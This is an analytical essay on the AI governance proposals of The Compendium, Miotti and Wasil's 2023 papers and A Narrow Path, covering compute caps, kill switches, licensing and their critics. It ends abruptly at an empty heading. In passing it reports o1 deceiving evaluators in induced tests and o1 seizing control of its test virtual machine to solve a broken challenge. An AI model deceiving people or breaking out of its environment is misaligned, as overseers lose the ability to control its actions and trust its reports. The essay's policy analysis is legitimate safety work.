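# The Compendium's Governance Proposals for Halting the Race to Superintelligence

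## The authors and their first proposals, 2023

The Compendium is a long online argument that the companies building ever more capable artificial intelligence are putting humanity at risk of extinction, and that governments must stop them. Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour, Chris Scammell, Andrea Miotti and Adam Shimi published it in autumn 2024. Miotti came from ControlAI, a non-profit campaign group. The other four came from Conjecture, a London AI company that Leahy and Alfour founded with Sid Black in 2022, and are listed as authors on LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)* page, an index of the company's research posts. The two organisations overlapped. Miotti gave both as an affiliation in 2023, and Leahy advised ControlAI while running Conjecture, then became ControlAI's US director when Conjecture wound down in 2026.

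*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) here means AI that can do every task a person can do on a computer, including AI research. Leahy, Alfour and colleagues are slightly inconsistent about this. Their summary opens by defining AGI as AI that exceeds human intelligence, but their argument depends only on the weaker definition. *Superintelligence* is AI that exceeds human abilities in every area. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The race* is the competition among companies, and increasingly states, to build AGI or superintelligence first.

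The Compendium argues that AI companies now make progress mainly by spending more resources, so they need not wait for new insights. On its account, once AI can do everything a person can do on a computer, it can do AI research and will quickly reach superintelligence. People would be powerless to control these systems as they reshaped the world. Humans would then die out through the systems' indifference rather than malice, much as other species have died out because of humans. Learning to live safely with superintelligence would take scientific breakthroughs and perhaps trillions of dollars, and Leahy and colleagues suspect there is not enough time.

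Two of these premises matter most for policy. If resources drive progress, a government can slow it by limiting hardware. If the step from AGI to superintelligence is fast, a government that waits for clear evidence of danger will probably act too late. Readers who reject the second premise will find the proposals below extremely strict, though others may wonder whether they are strict enough.

### The case against voluntary commitments

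The authors had a policy programme a year before The Compendium. In late October 2023, days before Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit, Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed three measures for governments in *Taking control*. Miotti signed for "Control AI & Conjecture" and Akash Wasil for ControlAI alone. They also said in advance how they would grade the summit. Endorsing voluntary measures would be "insufficient". Agreeing in principle to limit the scaling of AI systems and to demand proof of safety before development would be "adequate". Agreeing on concrete limits and committing to end the race would be "excellent".

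They had in mind the responsible scaling policy, a voluntary measure in which a company writes its own rules for testing its models for dangerous capabilities and managing what it finds. Anthropic had just published one. ARC Evaluations, an organisation that tests AI models, was promoting the idea, and the summit's organisers had included "responsible capabilities scaling" among the topics.

Miotti and Wasil make five complaints about such policies. First, the policies presume that a model is safe until an auditor shows otherwise, the reverse of the rule in other high-risk industries. Second, nobody outside the company enforces its policy, and the company may set it aside if it judges that a reckless competitor is the greater danger. Third, nobody has the safeguards that the policies will eventually require. Anthropic admitted that it did not yet know how to control the AGI-like systems it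 labelled "ASL-4". Fourth, the framework does not oblige a company to state what it will do if it finds that a model can, say, help to build a biological weapon. Fifth, the tests could be reassuring only with a complete list of dangerous capabilities and a reliable test for each, which no one has.

Some of these complaints are more serious than others. A legislature could supply the missing oversight and penalties, and a company could write down what it will do when a test goes badly. The complaint that companies may break their policies is also slightly at odds with the complaint that the policies commit them to nothing. But better drafting won't produce a safeguard that nobody has invented or a test that catches every dangerous capability. These two gaps move the argument beyond ordinary regulation and towards prohibition.

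### MAGIC, the compute cap and gating

The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would be the only institution in the world allowed to work on the most advanced AI. The idea came from Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis's *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), published the same month, which proposed a single secure facility and an immediate worldwide moratorium on everyone else's large training runs. Miotti and Wasil add closed sites, an isolated network, security clearances and researchers from every signatory country. MAGIC would study how to control powerful systems, and it could build them once its researchers and "world leaders" had compelling evidence that they could do so safely. MAGIC would therefore bear the burden of proof too, but it would also produce much of that evidence and set the limits that bind everyone else, making it both developer and regulator. Miotti and Wasil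 call the arrangement democratic oversight. They name China among the powers that would have to agree, but they do not specify how the members would vote.

MAGIC would also maintain a "kill switch". Officials would watch for signs of danger, raise an alarm if risk passed a set level, and then order developers or the owners of data centres to halt a training run or withdraw a model from use. Regular drills would show whether this worked. In one suggested drill, a government would arrange with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

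The global compute cap is the measure that would end the race, and it has two thresholds. Above a *moratorium threshold*, only MAGIC could train a model. Between that and a lower *danger threshold*, a company could train a model if it first convinced a MAGIC-certified regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Below the danger threshold, where Miotti and Wasil place the vast majority of AI development, MAGIC would have no authority. They propose 10²⁴ FLOP as the initial moratorium threshold and give no figure for the danger threshold. MAGIC would revise both as researchers found ways to get more capability from the same compute.

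They write that AGI might emerge outside MAGIC if the threshold were "too low" and that safe work would suffer if it were "too high", but they have the two reversed. To justify 10²⁴, they cite Hans Moravec's 1998 extrapolation that computers would match the human brain in the 2020s, the exam results of OpenAI's GPT-4 (such as 90th percentile on the American bar exam), and forecasts such as that of Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who gave even odds of AGI by 2028. This evidence supports acting quickly, but it doesn't show why the threshold should be 10²⁴ rather than a figure ten times higher or lower.

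Miotti and Wasil describe the cap as around the size of ChatGPT, but outside estimates put the training of the original GPT-4, which was already on sale, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the cap. The proposal therefore went further than freezing AI at the level of late 2023. It would have stopped any company from training another model on the scale of GPT-4, the best then available.

The third measure, gating, applies between the two thresholds. A company would have to show that the risk was acceptable before a critical training run and again before releasing the model, and government inspectors would check its evidence. Miotti and Wasil suggest that this evidence might show that the company understands how the system reaches its conclusions, that it can keep the model from ever producing certain content, or that bypassing the model's safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000.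 At minimum, they want compelling evidence that the system will not deceive people of its own accord.

Their model is nuclear regulation, where a regulator sets a numerical limit and the applicant must show that a reactor stays within it. They cite the 0.1 per cent limit in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals, but they describe it both as a limit on the increase in cancer rates and as a limit on the chance of any increase, which are different quantities. They put no number on the acceptable risk of extinction, and they concede that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". If that is right, no company could have met this requirement in 2023, and the lower threshold would have worked as a second ban until the science improved. The argument may well require this, but it means the regulated middle band was less permissive than it looked.

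The proposals called for a quick move from national law to treaty. One leading country, the United States or Britain, would impose a compute cap by executive order or similar means, register every large training run and build its own kill switch. It would then draft a treaty and present it at another summit within six months, and most of the major AI powers would sign within twelve. States that stayed out would face export controls on advanced chips and possibly sanctions, while members would get access to MAGIC's expertise. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) supplied a draft treaty, including a closing article that made the texts in six languages equally authentic. A second summit met in Seoul in May 2024, but no country signed such a treaty there or in the months that followed.

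### The polls

Miotti and Wasil say that the British and American public strongly support their proposals, citing five percentages without saying which country each comes from. Three are from an American poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that advocates AI regulation. According to the institute's *Poll Shows Voters Want Rules on Deep Fakes*, the polling company YouGov questioned 1,001 voters online from 18 to 21 July 2023, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. *Taking control* reports that 83 per cent believed that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, 82 per cent preferred slowing its development (8 per cent wanted to speed it up) and 82 per cent did not trust technology executives to regulate it.

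The published figures vary somewhat. The AI Policy Institute's home page, *Understanding AI's Trajectory to Inform the National Conversation*, also gives 82 per cent for slowing down, but its press release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, gives 72 per cent for slowing "development and usage". The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more 'concerned' than 'excited' about artificial intelligence development* gives 86 per cent for the accidental catastrophe. Different questions may explain the gaps, and every version shows a large majority.

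The two British figures need more care because they come from a poll that ControlAI itself commissioned, which YouGov ran on 18 and 19 October 2023. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) paraphrases most of the questions and gives no sample size. It reports that 78 per cent supported a global watchdog and 8 per cent opposed one. The other figure is more relevant to a ban. Miotti and Wasil write that 74 per cent wanted the government to prevent AI from "reaching superhuman capabilities". In ControlAI's own account, the 74 per cent agreed that policy should prevent AI from *rapidly* acquiring superhuman abilities, and support fell to 60 per cent for preventing it outright. The 60 per cent figure is still a majority, and it is the accurate one to quote. Sixty per cent also backed a treaty banning "smarter-than-human" AI. None of the published figures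 concerns a cap at 10²⁴ FLOP or a single world laboratory.

### What Conjecture asked for, and what Leahy said

By the summer, Conjecture had reached much the same position as a company. In July 2023 it addressed the Foundation Models Taskforce, a new British government body with £100 million in funding, led by the investor Ian Hogarth. Conjecture's *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce* (2023) already contains the two-tier scheme under other names. Training runs above a "Frontier Threshold" would need close monitoring and regular audits, and runs above a higher "Horizon Threshold" would be illegal by default until someone had a credible plan for predicting and controlling the resulting systems. Conjecture gave no figures for either threshold. It asked Britain to lead the creation of a "CERN for AI", which would take research on powerful autonomous systems away from private firms,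 and wanted companies to register large training runs in advance. It also made more modest requests, including private teaching sessions for Members of Parliament and a public dashboard, modelled on the one for COVID-19, showing AI companies' own estimates of extinction risk.

The document's reasoning about tests is its most useful part. An evaluator prompts a model in many ways and records what it does. If a dangerous ability doesn't appear, the evaluator may have tried the wrong prompts. Conjecture therefore wanted tests during training as well as after it, with a power to end the run if the model failed. Banning only the release of a dangerous model leaves the finished model on the company's servers, where staff can use it and thieves can steal it. This is a good argument for acting before training is complete, even for someone who doubts the rest of the programme.

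Conjecture's research aim fits this policy closely. Its *Ensuring a good future with advanced AI systems* describes the goal of its approach, Cognitive Emulation, as an architecture that limits what a system can do and makes it reason in ways people can follow and control. The company did not present this as a safe way to build superintelligence. Its *An introduction to Alignment* (2023) proposes first to "buy time", and meanwhile to work out how to keep AI below the superintelligent level. It adds that scaling up models in the hope of superintelligence "is reckless, and needs to stop".

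The research depends on the ban, because bounded systems protect nobody if a rival builds an unbounded one. The ban is also easier to defend if people can still have useful AI under it. The two don't fit together perfectly, because the limit on training compute applies regardless of design. An intelligible, well-bounded system would still be illegal if training it took more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

Leahy's personal statements went further than the company's. In March 2023 Leahy signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. That autumn, in a post under their own names, Leahy and Gabriel Alfour wrote that in a saner world "all AGI progress should have already stopped", and that otherwise there was a more than 10 per cent chance that everyone would die. They set no thresholds and exempted no laboratory. They spent most of the post accusing colleagues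 in AI safety of lying. These colleagues, they said, privately agreed with them but publicly backed responsible scaling policies because a halt seemed politically out of reach.

Readers objected that a person can want a $20 minimum wage and campaign for $15 without deceiving anyone. One asked whether most of the people the post attacked held the private belief it attributed to them. Both replies are fair, and the post is better evidence of what its two authors wanted than of hidden beliefs in others.

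A more awkward objection is that Conjecture could benefit commercially from a compute cap. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes Conjecture as a for-profit organisation backed by venture capital from investors including Nat Friedman and the brothers Patrick and John Collison. A cap would restrict OpenAI, Google and Anthropic most, and would leave room for a small firm selling a bounded alternative. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, an outside review, comes close to making this objection. It faults Conjecture for having no clear plan to balance profit against safety, and notes how much time Leahy spent with British policymakers.

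Neither Leahy nor Alfour seems to have directly answered the point about larger rivals. They could have said that the prohibition would also bind Conjecture, and that a "CERN for AI" would close AGI research to every private company. That answer would be only partly convincing, because a company that has already renounced such research loses little when the law forbids it. Leahy joined ControlAI in 2026, as Conjecture was closing. The move suggests that Leahy still wanted limits on AI once the company stood to gain little from them, but it is weak evidence because Leahy did not have to give up a going business.

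## What The Compendium asks for, 2024

The 2023 proposals included thresholds, deadlines and a draft treaty. The Compendium has the broader purpose of persuading readers who know nothing about AI that the race has to stop. In *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview from November 2024, Leahy said the group wrote it because the arguments were scattered across blog posts and interviews, most of them intended for specialists. Leahy also wanted to "drive a wedge" between people who want to prevent AGI and people who call it dangerous but want to build it anyway. In Leahy's experience, policymakers in Washington hear from AI safety groups that AI could kill everyone, ask whether they should ban it, and are baffled when the answer is no.

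### The argument for stopping

The argument has four steps, starting with the claim that AGI would quickly lead to superintelligence. Leahy and colleagues roughly estimate that, later in this process, an AI about as capable as all of humanity could pass every human scientific frontier within weeks or months.

The second step is that nobody will learn to make such systems safe in time. That would require reconciling the values of different cultures and states, and advancing every technical field enough to predict the consequences of a powerful AI's actions. AI could do some of this research, but people would still have to check it, which The Compendium compares to "a group of preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins". The third step is that existing governance cannot stop the race. The Compendium concludes that people must oppose the race itself and build global institutions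 that can control the technology.

Several early readers doubted the second step. One thought that human oversight and careful scaling had a decent chance of keeping AI reasonably aligned with what people want. This reader expected no sudden jump in ability, and compared oversight to smart scientists reviewing the work of somewhat smarter ones, who would have to reveal all their unfinished thinking and undergo tests in extreme situations. Another reader suggested that people need not settle their disagreements about values if AI systems follow a constitution with rules for resolving conflicts and making amendments. The authors answered neither point in the launch discussion. They did respond to complaints that The Compendium never showed in detail why a godlike AI would cause extinction. They wrote that technical readers had raised this much more often than others, and that they were working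 on better arguments.

The dispute about oversight is largely about how fast AI improves. The first reader's picture is plausible if each generation is only slightly better than the last and people have a year to study it, but if a new one arrives every few weeks, reviewers won't finish studying one before the next appears. The comparison with preschoolers assumes a large jump, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts there will be one.

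### Why the authors reject reactive governance

*The Compendium* uses "reactive governance" to mean policies that act only after someone has detected a dangerous capability. Its main target is again the responsible scaling policy and similar policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies. It finds that they specify which capabilities would call for new safeguards, such as security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and when a company would halt its plans to release a model.

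The Compendium repeats the 2023 complaints that such policies reverse the normal burden of proof and that no government enforces them, and adds that the companies can amend their own rules. It also makes a new political argument, that people dispute a threshold most fiercely when a model reaches it. It cites the "AI effect", the habit of dismissing whatever computers have just learned to do as routine and reserving the name "real AI" for what they cannot do yet. This argument is a reply to the optimistic view that a model will cross a dangerous threshold before any real disaster and that the alarm will bring governments together.

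The AI effect is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is mostly about the word "intelligent". People can refuse to call a chess program intelligent without denying that it wins. A legislature could also choose the test and its consequence in advance, so that a positive result would not require a new debate. The company would still have every reason to dispute the result. Even so, The Compendium's argument is stronger against plans that leave the political decision until after the threshold is crossed than against thresholds already written into law.

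The Compendium's most recent example of a contested danger drew objections at once. It said that people had questioned reports of deception by o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. One commenter called the passage very misleading, arguing that the evaluators had induced the deception to test what o1 was capable of, so critics had good reason to doubt that it showed a natural tendency to deceive. The authors replied that a handful of people had made the same complaint. They promised to reread the literature on o1 and said they would probably change the wording, either to correct the criticism or to make it clearer.

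If the critics of the o1 reports were right, people contested that threshold because the evidence was poor, and they should have. To support its claim, The Compendium needs cases in which a model clearly had a dangerous capability and interested parties explained it away. But governments will seldom get evidence that nobody can reasonably question, and a policy that requires such evidence may take effect too late.

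Another reader disputed the word "reactive". Responsible scaling policies define a danger level before any model reaches it and require safeguards to be ready when one does, so they do not wait for harm. This correction is fair, since The Compendium treats waiting for a capability as the same as waiting for an accident, but it does not undermine the paper's point about the burden of proof.

The Compendium also says it is a mistake to assume that a *warning shot*, an AI incident serious enough to frighten people but small enough to survive, would make countries coordinate. The same reader had never seen anyone state this assumption, and pointed out that AI companies were already in discussions with the American government without any such incident. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a more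 careful version of the argument. It leaves open whether alarming events will come, and claims only that society is not prepared to take full advantage of them. This claim is easier to defend, and it suggests that governments could prepare by agreeing beforehand on what they would do.

### The charge that companies have co-opted safety work

Leahy and colleagues accuse the companies racing to build superintelligence of co-opting many of the efforts meant to restrain them. They write that these companies undermine regulation, cut corners on safety and increasingly stoke conflict between states to justify racing.

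On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Leahy compared AI companies with tobacco, asbestos and oil companies. He said a company that profits from the status quo can protect it without winning the argument about harm, as long as it prolongs that argument by asking for more studies, evaluations and committees. Such a company will also prefer voluntary commitments and its own technical standards. Leahy's example is a Senate hearing at which Richard Blumenthal quoted a 2015 warning by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about machine intelligence and human survival. By Leahy's account, Blumenthal assumed the warning was about jobs, and Altman agreed.

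Money only partly explains the race. Leahy sorts the people driving it into five overlapping groups. The "utopists", among whom Leahy counts Anthropic and many people at OpenAI, believe they can build AGI for everyone's benefit. Large technology companies want power and now supply most of the resources. Accelerationists think all new technology is good, a small group of "zealots" would welcome the replacement of humanity, and opportunists go where the money is. The distinction matters for regulation because Leahy thinks big companies are more predictable than utopists, who can justify almost anything by the paradise to come. If AGI were a long way off, Leahy would even prefer to see the big companies in charge.

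Leahy adds that AI companies end up led by people who aren't worried enough about AGI to refuse to build it, because anyone who is will leave or never join. The leaders' confidence is therefore poor evidence that the work is safe. This is a good point, but it applies to campaigners too, since people who think AGI will go well don't found groups to stop it. Leahy also claimed on the podcast to be financially independent and so free to criticise anyone, while he was running an AI company that had taken venture capital.

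The Compendium's specific accusations are weaker than its general one. It accuses Anthropic of breaking its word by releasing Claude, a state-of-the-art model, after writing that it did not generally publish "this kind of work" for fear of speeding up AI progress. A reader quoted the rest of the passage, in which Anthropic said it had held back the first Claude in 2022 and released it once the gap with other public models had narrowed. The reader took "publish" to mean publishing research methods, which makes it much harder to see the release as a contradiction.

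The same reader objected to how The Compendium treats two kinds of safety research. The Compendium says that companies can use *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how a model works internally, to race faster. It also says that *scalable oversight*, methods for supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to judge, merely trains problems away one at a time and helps Anthropic sell chatbots. The reader saw no explanation of how interpretability would speed up the race, and thought scalable oversight far too broad a field to dismiss. Even if both objections are right, the conflict of interest remains, because a company that sells AI and also pays for much of the research into its dangers has a reason to favour research that lets it keep selling.

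### China and the logic of racing

The accusation about stoking conflict refers to what its supporters call the "entente" strategy, under which the United States would build AGI before China does. Leahy says these supporters are trying to deceive the American government. He also says that most of them have never thought through how China would respond, which is hard to reconcile with a calculated deception.

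Leahy's case against the strategy itself is better, and it has two parts. The first compares the strategy to Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a 1980s plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. A nearly complete shield might have tempted the Soviet Union to strike while it still could. In the same way, a nuclear-armed China that expected American AGI to destroy its government might act before the system was ready. This argument would apply even if the Americans knew how to build AGI safely.

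The second part is that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Leahy says America gains nothing by racing, because if China races, everyone dies anyway, and America joining in would only make that happen slightly sooner.

That holds if the chance of safe superintelligence is practically zero, but it may fail if the chance is merely low. Suppose that China, racing alone, has a 10 per cent chance of building a safe system, and that American competition cuts the chance that the winner's system is safe to 8 per cent, with each side equally likely to win. Suppose also that Americans value a safe Chinese system half as much as a safe American one. Staying out is then worth 0.05 to them (10 per cent of a half), and racing is worth 0.06 (8 per cent of three-quarters), even though racing makes extinction more likely.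 This calculation leaves out the possibility of an agreement that stops both countries, which Leahy complains that supporters of the race have ruled out without trying. If American restraint made such an agreement even a little more likely, the result could easily reverse.

So much depends on whether a joint halt is possible. One reader agreed that a fast move from AGI to superintelligence would be very dangerous, and doubted that an American lead over China would leave enough time to solve the safety problem. But the reader thought The Compendium did little to settle whether a feasible alternative existed.

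### What states and citizens should do

The Compendium's demands on states are mostly general aims. In their summary, Leahy and colleagues call for opposition to the race and for global governance "mature enough to develop technology conscientiously and justly", but they attach no compute limit, institution or deadline to either demand. Those details appear in the 2023 proposals and in A Narrow Path, the plan published alongside The Compendium.

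Leahy was more definite on the Future of Life Institute podcast, where he said that no private company should build AGI in the foreseeable future and that humanity should decide democratically whether anyone ever does. He also said the heads of AI companies should tell the president, the United Nations and every newspaper that will listen that they are in a race they cannot stop alone, and ask governments to stop everyone together.

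Some of The Compendium's claims about cost make a halt look harder to maintain. It says the barrier to entry in AI is low and quickly diminishing, and cites an estimate by the investor Paul Graham that the price of training for a given performance had fallen a hundredfold in each of the previous two years. A reader calculated that at that rate a model like GPT-4, if it had cost $100 million, would cost $10,000 by March 2025, and found this hard to believe. The reader also pointed out that the cost of reaching the frontier is rising, even if the cost of catching up with an old model is falling.

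Leahy went further in the interview, saying that AGI could probably run on the computing power used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, if someone knew how to build it. By outside estimates, training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a third of the cap that Miotti and Wasil proposed in 2023. Leahy still expected a large company to build AGI first, with a gigantic training run, in which case a limit on hardware would delay it. But a sufficiently good new method could make the limit ineffective, however often regulators revised it.

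A harsher critic wrote that an uncharitable reader could take the governance chapter as "a manifesto for world domination", and that its supporters lacked the political strength to carry it out. The critic said that fewer than a dozen people attended the protests of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt. The replies were mostly about the critic's comparison between AI and military coups. Leahy's insistence on a democratic decision partly answers the first charge. But a body able to stop every AI laboratory on Earth would be extremely powerful, and calling for a just body does not explain how people would control it. The 2023 polls found wide support for slowing AI down, which protest attendance measures poorly, though attendance is a better guide to how many people will act on that support.

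The Compendium asks citizens to learn the arguments, discuss them with friends and family, post about them, and write to politicians. Leahy suggested spending an hour or two a week on this and warned against making it one's whole life, because people who do that burn out. He said listeners could begin by writing down what future they want, what they are unsure about and whom they could ask. He wanted people from unions, universities and faith groups to take part, as well as technologists.

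One sympathetic reader found this anticlimactic, arguing that a document that calls AI the most important issue in the world, and says nearly everyone is approaching it wrongly, should not end by telling people "to post on Twitter and talk to your friends". The reader added that experts ready to devote their careers to the problem would want something more ambitious. An author replied that the group had cut a section on how civic action, communication and coordination "add up to preventing extinction" because they could not make the point well enough before their deadline. The author said a second version should include bigger projects. Asked about government jobs, the same author called them good and necessary, but was speaking personally because the co-authors had different views on governance.

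Leahy gave something like the missing explanation later that month. He argued that politicians have far more demands on their attention than they can meet, and one who keeps raising a strange subject may lose office. Once many constituents write about it, the subject stops being strange, and the politician can ask questions and look for allies. Leahy also said that many powerful people had never heard the case for AI risk, and described a man who got three meetings by emailing his representatives a weekly summary of AI news. The anecdote suggests that small actions can win a hearing, but it is only one case, and three meetings are far from a global ban. ControlAI has since made such actions quicker. Its *How You Can Help* offers tools for contacting lawmakers in one to three minutes and weekly tasks for people with five minutes to spare.

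Leahy and colleagues called The Compendium a "living document", and readers soon gave them reasons to revise it. Besides the passage on o1, they agreed to check its electricity figures. The Compendium had compared the consumption of AI training data centres with that of up to 1,000 American households, but a reader calculated that a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws as much power as about 121,000 households.

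Leahy and Alfour returned to the subject in *The Compendium (2025)*, an episode of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk released on 30 March 2025. They discussed three levels of safety: alignment, where an AI shares people's goals; corrigibility, where it lets people correct it or switch it off; and boundedness, where there are limits on what it can do. On governance, the conversation covered kill switches, international coordination, the difficulty of measuring whether a policy works, and experimental government, with a reference to Article 37-1 of the French constitution, which allows laws to include trial provisions for a limited purpose and period. Such trials suit cases where a legislature can correct its mistakes later, so given how dangerous Leahy and Alfour think AGI is, governments would have to run them before anyone builds it.

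## A Narrow Path: the detailed plan and whether it could be enforced

Most of the policy detail missing from The Compendium is in *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024; the last two names are usernames), posted shortly before it on 7 October. The plan assumes that AI could cause human extinction and sets out three phases meant to solve the problem for at least 20 years. In Safety, countries pass laws that stop anyone from building superintelligence. In Stability, international institutions keep those laws from collapsing under rivalry between states. In Flourishing, scientists learn to build very capable AI that people can control.

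In *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview from the same month, Miotti called the 20-year figure a "forcing function". Having a specific number made the authors ask whether their measures would stop superintelligence for that long or only help a little. The figure also allows for slow governments. The plan estimates that superintelligence is 3 to 15 years away, so its national measures have to start at once.

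One reader checked the factual claims in the plan's introduction and judged about half of them properly supported. One of the poorly supported claims, that people can create an AI to rival humanity, cited a 2023 article about giving ChatGPT an IQ test, though the reader thought the claim was probably true. Poor citations don't weaken the policy much, because the plan takes the risk of extinction as a premise, but they won't persuade a legislator who doubts that premise.

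### Four prohibitions and three licences

The Safety phase bans superintelligence, along with three other things that could lead to it or make the remaining limits useless. One is AI that improves AI. Miotti argues that such a system could soon get past any limit a government had set, too fast for people to follow. To avoid restricting ordinary programming, A Narrow Path coins the term *found systems* for AI produced by mathematical optimisation, such as ChatGPT's models, rather than written by a person. Found systems may not improve other found systems, but people may still improve AI, and handwritten code may still optimise other handwritten code.

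Miotti's clearest example of a breach was GPT-4 giving considerable help in developing GPT-5. Using AI to transcribe a meeting about AI development would be legal, and so would Nvidia's use of AI to design chips. Courts would settle the cases in between. The chip exemption is a sizeable gap because better chips allow larger training runs. A reader of *A Narrow Path* thought this ban would be too unpopular to pass, or too weak to be useful. The authors replied that their definition covered "a very small subset of all AI activities", and then faced the objection that it includes ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system. It does include them, but the ban restricts only their use in developing AI, so a company could still use ChatGPT to write its advertisements.

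The plan also bans AI that can break out of its environment, because such AI could not be contained. Miotti's example was OpenAI's o1, which was given a broken computer-security challenge during testing. It gained control of the virtual machine running the challenge, started a new environment and solved the challenge there, though it never left the server. Companies would have to show that their systems could not break out.

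The last prohibition covers "unbounded" AI, systems whose developers cannot say in advance what they will and won't be able to do. An engineer knows how many cars a bridge can carry before it is built, and Miotti thinks the developers of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein program, can be similarly confident that it will do nothing but predict the shapes of proteins. A general system might be allowed too, if its developer could show, for example, that it had learned no chemistry and could not work any out. But Miotti says developers still discover new abilities in their models a year after testing them. If so, no chatbot of 2024 could have passed, and this rule may be the strictest of the four.

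ControlAI later turned the four prohibitions into powers for a national regulator. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for American lawmakers, adds three licences:

- A *training licence* for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The developer must present a plan for managing the risks, including how to shut the system down.
- A *compute licence* for data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second. The operator must track its hardware and know who its customers are, so that nobody can train a large model there in secret.
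- An *application licence* for anyone building a product on a licensed model. The developer must declare its purpose, which stops a company from modifying an approved model into something more dangerous. Approval is automatic if a new application adds no significant capability.

A British version of ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* has the same thresholds. It also corrects a slip in the American text, which forbids unbounded systems "unless a robust safety case cannot be made", the opposite of what ControlAI means.

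The 10²⁵ figure is ten times the 2023 cap, and a company could exceed it with permission. Training the original GPT-4 would have been illegal under the 2023 proposal but would only have needed a licence under the new plan. ControlAI had become more lenient about compute but stricter about what a system can do. The prohibitions also apply below the thresholds, and the regulator could block a system's access to outside networks if it judged that access unsafe, even if the system's owner had granted it.

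### The international bodies and the long-term goal

National laws would not last long if other countries ignored them. In the Stability phase, an International AI Safety Commission would therefore do for AI what the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. It would monitor stocks of computing power, check that each member had a licensing system and enforced the prohibitions, and let members inspect one another. States that broke the rules would face sanctions. To keep the most dangerous systems from spreading freely, the plan would bar developers from publishing those systems' weights.

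The incentive to join is the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD). This joint laboratory would do research too risky for private companies, under the kind of security governments use for military secrets, and would share the results with members once it had shown them to be safe. In 2023 Miotti wanted MAGIC, the proposed world laboratory, to both police other developers and do its own research. A Narrow Path gives these jobs to separate bodies, which is an improvement. It doesn't explain how GUARD would safely do research that nobody else can, although GUARD would aim for controllable tools and not superintelligence.

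The podcast's host asked whether a country such as Nigeria could count on getting these benefits, since a powerful biology tool can also help make a pathogen. Miotti conceded that some results might go to member governments but not to the public. A poorer state would then have to trust GUARD to decide what was safe to share, and Miotti didn't say how members would settle disputes over those decisions.

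The Flourishing phase depends on a science that does not yet exist. Miotti wants a way to measure intelligence, as thermometers measure temperature, and a theory that predicts a system's abilities before anyone trains it. Researchers could start by giving AI the same tasks as remote workers and recording where it fails. The host objected that inventors usually build first and understand later, as they did with the steam engine. Miotti replied that a factory explosion leaves survivors who can learn from it. This is a good reply if an AI failure could kill everyone, but it also means that researchers must develop much of the theory by studying systems too weak to cause such a failure.

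| | Miotti and Wasil (2023) | The Compendium (2024) | *A Narrow Path* (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is banned | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP outside MAGIC | The race to AGI and superintelligence; no technical limit given | Superintelligence, AI improving AI, breakout and unbounded AI |
| By whom | National governments, then MAGIC under a treaty | States and global institutions that it does not specify | National regulators, then the International AI Safety Commission |
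| For how long | No end date | No end date | At least 20 years |
| What remains allowed | Small models freely, larger ones with approval, MAGIC's own work | No list given | Narrow tools, handwritten software, licensed models, GUARD's research |

### How a compute limit wears out

These thresholds can be translated into training time. A cluster of 16,000 AI chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, does 6.4 × 10¹⁸ per second in total. It would take about 72 days to reach 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly twice the estimated training compute of GPT-4, but less than two days to reach 10²⁴. An inspector who visits once a month could easily miss a run that short.

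Miotti proposed a ceiling on the computing power in any one building, so that governments could calculate how long an illicit training run would take. A data centre just below ControlAI's licensing threshold of 10¹⁷ operations per second would take more than three years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti expected splitting a run across many sites to be inefficient, because the chips must exchange data constantly and the internet is much slower than the cables inside a data centre.

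Better methods are a bigger problem. Suppose that every year researchers halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. After 20 years, a fixed cap would allow 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much effective compute as on the day it became law. A government could keep pace by halving the cap every year, but a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would then fall to about 10¹⁹ FLOP over the same period. One chip from the example could perform that many operations in under seven hours, so enforcement would have to cover home computers.

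The plan's main answer is a test of ability. The law would treat an AI that outperformed human remote workers as though it had crossed a compute threshold, however little computing power had gone into it. Miotti said the same test would help with models like o1, which get better results by doing more computation after training. The ban on AI improving AI would also remove one source of better methods, but people could keep looking for them, and inspectors could test a model only once it exists. If a system reached human level by an unexpected route, regulators would therefore be responding after the fact, which is the reactive governance The Compendium rejects.

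### A stricter draft

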